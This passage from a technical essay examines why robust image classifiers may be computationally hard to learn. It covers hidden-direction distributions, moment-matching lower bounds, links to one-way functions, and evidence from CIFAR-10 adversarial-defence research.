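Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If an efficient robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient learner can find one, then one-way functions exist. The proof applies the adversary's perturbation to samples from both classes. The robust classifier still distinguishes the perturbed classes, so their distributions are far apart, but no efficient learner can distinguish them. An earlier theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function, provided that both can be sampled efficiently.

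The hidden-direction task meets these conditions if it is as hard as Bubeck and colleagues believe. A computer can easily draw samples once it has picked the hidden directions, and the adversary only has to set the label coordinate to zero. A proof that no efficient algorithm solves the task would therefore imply that one-way functions exist, and hence that P ≠ NP. Without such a proof, researchers can support the claim of hardness only with lower bounds in restricted models and reductions from unproven assumptions.

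Some tasks that are hard to learn robustly would also give a weak form of public-key encryption. If anyone can generate fresh samples of both classes, a sender can encrypt a bit by transmitting a perturbed sample of the corresponding class, which only the holder of the robust classifier can decrypt. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if image classification gave such a system. They suggest an optimistic reading in which efficient robust learning is possible for natural tasks and nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

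As they point out, their converse supports that reading less than it seems to, because it uses a strict definition of hardness in which a single efficient adversary produces perturbations that defeat every efficient learner. Attackers of image classifiers usually tailor their perturbations to a particular network, so robust learning on photographs could be hard without satisfying the definition, and the converse would then not yield a one-way function.

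## How contrived the distribution is

Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution with a few unusual directions, but the hidden-direction task can still be relevant to them if its hardness comes from properties that real data could share. Most of the task's artificial features only simplify the proof, but moment matching is essential.

### Moment matching alone is enough

The 2017 proof requires the one-dimensional distribution A to match the Gaussian's low moments and to have finite chi-squared distance from the Gaussian. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) removes the second requirement. It proves that with m matched moments, a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a query with a tolerance of about d^(−m/4), up to a factor that depends only on m and the number of hidden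 directions. Simulating a query that precise takes around d^(m/2) samples. The exponent cannot improve much in general, because in one instance a single query of tolerance d^(−(m+2)/4) is enough.

The older proof expands the density of A in Hermite polynomials, which fails when the squared coefficients have an infinite sum. The new proof expands the query instead. Queries are bounded, so their squared coefficients always have a finite sum, and for a typical hidden direction the degree-i part of a query can shift the query's average by only about d^(−i/4). For example, raising the variance along one hidden direction from 1 to 2 raises the average squared length of the input by 1. At d = 10,000, the squared length varies by about 141 from sample to sample, so the shift is hard to detect with a query that tracks squared length.

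Moment matching is also necessary for hardness, because without it a learner can compare low-order averages, as in the example of two points against three. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves that, under mild extra conditions, moment matching is sufficient for hardness in the sum-of-squares framework too.

The newer theorem proves a statistical-query lower bound for exactly flat layers when v can be any direction. Halving a finite list of candidate directions no longer works in that case, because the layers of half of all directions cover nearly the whole space, and a halving query then has almost the same average whichever half contains v. Lattice reduction still finds v efficiently, so it does beat a statistical-query lower bound on a real-valued problem, which Bubeck and colleagues had said would be a breakthrough. The statistical-query proof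 therefore doesn't need the blur, but the task still needs it to block lattice reduction.

### How close the match has to be

No real dataset matches Gaussian moments exactly. The theorem allows a mismatch ν, meaning that every polynomial of degree up to m, scaled so that its square averages 1 under the Gaussian, has an average within ν of its Gaussian average. The bound then covers only tolerances larger than about ν, so with ν = 0.001 it doesn't apply to learners with much more than a million samples. An exponential lower bound at exponentially small tolerance requires an exponentially small mismatch.

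Evenly spaced layers come close to this without any tuning. If a distribution is supported on the integers, with weights proportional to the Gaussian density, its variance differs from 1 by about 2 × 10^(−7). At a spacing of one half, the difference is about 10^(−32). *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) describes a small change to the distribution that makes an approximate match exact and raises its chi-squared distance by little more than a constant factor.

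The formal theorem is weaker at realistic sizes than the rule d^(−m/4) suggests. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* uses a simplified version with tolerance d^(−m/16), which requires m to be at most √d/log d, or about 10 at d = 10,000. The bound then covers tolerances down to about 0.003, which corresponds to roughly 100,000 samples per query, and it holds only for d above an unspecified constant.

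Moment matching in photographs would mean that once an adversary has erased the fragile cues, the average product of any few pixel values is almost the same for cats as for dogs. This is hard to believe of whole classes, because adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already finds robust differences between them. Moment matching could describe only the differences that adversarial training misses.

### The Gaussian background

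A hidden-direction distribution is by definition exactly Gaussian in every direction other than the hidden one, but the general method works with other backgrounds as long as the average over the background doesn't help the learner. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) proves a statistical-query bound for discrete data with K categories, using hard cases that match m moments of a binomial distribution. A learner needs either at least exp(c√K) queries, for some constant c, or a query with tolerance below 2K^(−(m+1)/8).

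Let G be any known, efficiently computable function on Gaussian vectors, such as a neural generator that turns noise into pictures. Applying G to the hidden-direction data gives pictures that are at least as hard to classify as the original data, however realistic they look. This is because a learner that could classify the pictures could also classify the original data by applying G to its samples first. Any query h about the pictures is the query h(G(x)) about the original points.

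The classifier remains robust if G never brings two distant points close together. If G shrinks distances by at most a factor of 10, the classes stay at least a tenth as far apart, and the rule "choose the nearer class" keeps a tenth of its robust radius. So the data don't have to look Gaussian, but they must have a hidden part that is unrelated to everything the learner can already see. Images may well violate this condition, since Bardone and Goldt's experiments suggest that correlations between easy and hard features guide a network to the hard ones.

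### A huge family of directions

The lower bound applies to a learner that must handle exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, which need not be uniformly random. *An Optimized Franz-Parisi Criterion and its Equivalence with SQ Lower Bounds* (2025) derives hardness from how much two random directions overlap, and it also covers sparse directions, where most coordinates are zero. The proof for sparse directions differs mainly in using a new bound on the overlap.

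Very sparse directions are easy, though. If v is known to have two nonzero coordinates of equal size, then at d = 10,000 there are about 100 million possible directions, and the learner can test each one. With ten nonzero coordinates there are more than 10^36, too many to test. Prior knowledge about the hidden features can therefore make an intractable family manageable, and image classifiers are built with a lot of it. Convolutional networks, for example, are designed on the assumption that useful features are local and can appear anywhere in the picture. A lower bound for arbitrary directions does not apply to a learner whose assumptions rule out nearly all of them, provided the assumptions are right.

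### The fragile cue

The hardness proof doesn't need the label coordinate, so critics can say the hardness comes from the hidden-direction problem. A label coordinate that is always right is unrealistic, but the construction also works if it is sometimes wrong.

Suppose the extra coordinate points to the right class for 95 per cent of inputs and to the wrong one for the rest. A learner for the original pair can still generate this data by setting the extra coordinate of each labelled sample at random with these odds, so robust learning stays as hard as before. An efficient statistical-query learner now gets about 95 per cent accuracy on clean data and does no better than chance under attack, which is closer to how ordinary networks behave.

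### The robust radius

The radius in the 2018 theorem is very small compared with the inputs. At d = 1,000,000, √(ln d) is about 3.7, or about 0.4 per cent of the inputs' length of 1,000. By comparison, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a perturbation of length 1.7. If a typical value is about one half, the image has length 28, and the perturbation is about 6 per cent of that.

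The small radius comes from the method of proof, whose correlation bound weakens with every hidden direction. A different argument adds the directions one at a time, much like the chain of distributions that extends the lattice evidence to many directions:

1. Start from a plain Gaussian cloud and fix a query.
2. Replace the Gaussian with A along one random direction, then along a second direction perpendicular to the first, and so on up to k.
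3. At each step, average the query over the positions along the directions already replaced. This leaves a bounded function on a Gaussian cloud with slightly fewer dimensions, and the next hidden direction is a random direction in that cloud.
4. Apply the one-direction bound. The query's average barely moves, except for a tiny share of directions.

After k steps, the total change is at most k times the change allowed at one step.

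For example, with ten points against eleven, σ = 0.03, d = 10,000 and k = 1,000, each step moves a query's average by more than 10^(−6) for fewer than one direction in 10^32. Over 1,000 steps and two classes, the query's averages stay within 0.001 of the Gaussian average for all but about one in 10^29 choices of the hidden directions. A learner with tolerance 0.001 therefore needs more than 10^28 queries, yet the majority rule has a robust radius of about 2.9 and an error below one in a billion. At this dimension, the correlation bound for subspaces gives no useful result for more than about 20 directions.

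If k is a fixed fraction of d and m is a small power of d, the radius grows like √(d/m), which is much closer to the length of the inputs. The 2018 preprint left open whether a radius of about √(log d) was the best possible. The cryptographic task has a larger radius, but its hardness depends on an unproven assumption. The step-by-step argument needs no such assumption, although it covers only statistical queries.

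### Natural-looking problems with the same hard core

Hidden directions also appear in problems that nobody designed to be hard. Diakonikolas and colleagues list earlier bounds of this kind for mixture models, learning half-spaces from noisy labels, small neural networks and simple generative models, and add several of their own. One is for deciding whether data are Gaussian or have a fixed share of points exactly on some flat surface through the origin. The hard case has a point mass at zero along the hidden direction, which makes the chi-squared distance infinite, so the 2017 result gave no useful bound. Another is for learning a periodic function, where the output is a cosine of the position along an unknown direction, with a little noise added.

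Some of these bounds are much weaker than the one for the 2018 task. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression when a small share of the data is corrupted. In its hard instance, the distribution hidden along an unknown direction matches only three Gaussian moments for each value of the output, so the difficulty is polynomial. The paper gives a fast algorithm that uses a number of samples proportional to d, up to logarithms and a power of the corrupted share. To get a much smaller error, an efficient statistical-query algorithm needs queries that take on the order of d² samples to simulate. At d = 10,000, that is 100 million samples instead of 10,000, before other factors.

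The bound divides d² by a term that grows exponentially with the reciprocal of the corrupted share. If 5 per cent of the data are corrupt and the constant in the exponent is 1, that term is e^20, or about 500 million, and the bound is vacuous at this dimension. Adil and colleagues state that the bound is informative only when the corrupted share is at least of order 1/log d.

These results show that hidden directions matter beyond a single paper, but a natural problem can still have a contrived hard distribution. Linear regression with corrupted data is a common task, but the lower bound is for the worst corruption an adversary could choose. Most real corrupted datasets are probably easier.

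### Evidence from images

Three kinds of evidence bear on the four explanations for adversarial examples, and none of them singles out one explanation.

The first is the distance between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack can change each value by at most 0.031, so some classifier labels all these images correctly and resists the attack around each of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the explanation that no robust classifier exists, because the measurement covers only a finite sample.

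Samples in high dimension can be far apart simply because there are few of them, so large distances between samples from two classes don't show that the classes themselves are well separated. For example, suppose a hyperplane through the centre of a standard Gaussian divides it into two classes. At d = 10,000, 50,000 samples are all at least 130 apart, yet most new points lie within distance 1 of the boundary.

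Human vision is better evidence that a robust classifier exists. Bubeck and colleagues rely on it, while noting that Elsayed and colleagues produced images that fool both people and networks. People also classify images quickly, which counts against the possibility that a robust rule exists but is too slow to use. But people start with a visual system that evolution shaped, so their success does not show that a short training run on 50,000 labelled pictures could find the same rule.

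The third kind of evidence is progress in defences. In 2018 the best defence had below 50 per cent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74 per cent against a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 8/255. They trained large networks with added synthetic images, using about a fifth less computation than the previous best method. Their fitted trends level off near 90 per cent. People also scored near 90 per cent on attacked images in a small test, and the researchers attribute the errors to attacks that change a picture until its original label no longer fits.

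If the real ceiling is 90 per cent, six years of work closed more than half of the gap. Better methods therefore had yet to be found in 2018, as the fourth explanation holds. The role of data is less clear. A generator trained only on the original 50,000 images adds no information about real photographs beyond what those images contain. If its synthetic images help, earlier training did not extract all the usable information in the originals, so the shortage was at least partly of methods or computation.

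Too little data can still be the limit for some features. A lemma in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* implies that no test, however slow, can reliably detect a hidden direction whose chi-squared distance from the Gaussian is below about d/(8n), where d is the dimension and n is the number of samples. For 50,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions, this threshold is about 0.008. Features below it would be examples of the second explanation.

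The last stretch could still be intractable. In a two-class task, for example, 70 per cent of the inputs might have robust features that training can find, while in the other 30 per cent the classes differ only along hidden directions. Robust accuracy would rise steadily with better methods, more data and larger networks, then stop at about 85 per cent, because guessing gets half of the hard inputs right. Up to that point, the curve would look the same as it would for a task with no hard inputs. Polynomial difficulty, as in the regression example, could also produce slow, steady gains without intractability.

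However, a hypothesis about only the unsolved remainder is hard to test, because any improvement can shrink the remainder rather than refute the hypothesis. A plateau would not settle the question either, since it could come from ambiguous images, too little data, or a training method that misses an easy robust rule, as gradient descent does on clustered data.

### What counts as natural

Bubeck and colleagues say the most important question for their thesis is whether a similar hardness result holds for natural distributions. It is the first of three open problems in the 2018 preprint and the only one kept in the 2019 version. They describe the idea of a natural distribution as "fuzzy", and without an agreed definition nobody can prove or refute a theorem about natural images.

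A critic can object that a definition would not help, because hardness is a property of families of distributions and CIFAR-10 comes from a single distribution. No lower bound can hold for a single distribution, since a trivial algorithm can ignore the data and output the right classifier. The 2018 theorem rules out a learner that succeeds for every hidden subspace, but a method for classifying photographs only has to work on one distribution.

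The objection is logically correct, but someone still has to find the algorithm that outputs the right classifier. The counting argument shows that any fixed learner with a feasible number of queries fails on all but a tiny fraction of the hidden directions, which is stronger than a worst-case result. If the robust features of natural data were like a random draw from such a family, a method designed without knowledge of them would almost certainly miss them. The dispute is therefore about whether natural features resemble a random draw. For photographs, a random draw is a poor model, because researchers have tuned architectures and training recipes on the same few image datasets for years and the world that cameras record has a great deal of regular structure.

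Degwekar and colleagues give another reason for doubt, because a natural task that was hard in their strict sense would yield a one-way function, and few people expect to get one from classifying pictures of animals. A convincing result on natural data would probably have to start from a generator that researchers accept as a good model of images, then show that a hidden direction in its input noise corresponds to something people can see. The reduction through G handles the first part for any generator, but it doesn't establish whether the hidden classes would mean anything to a person.
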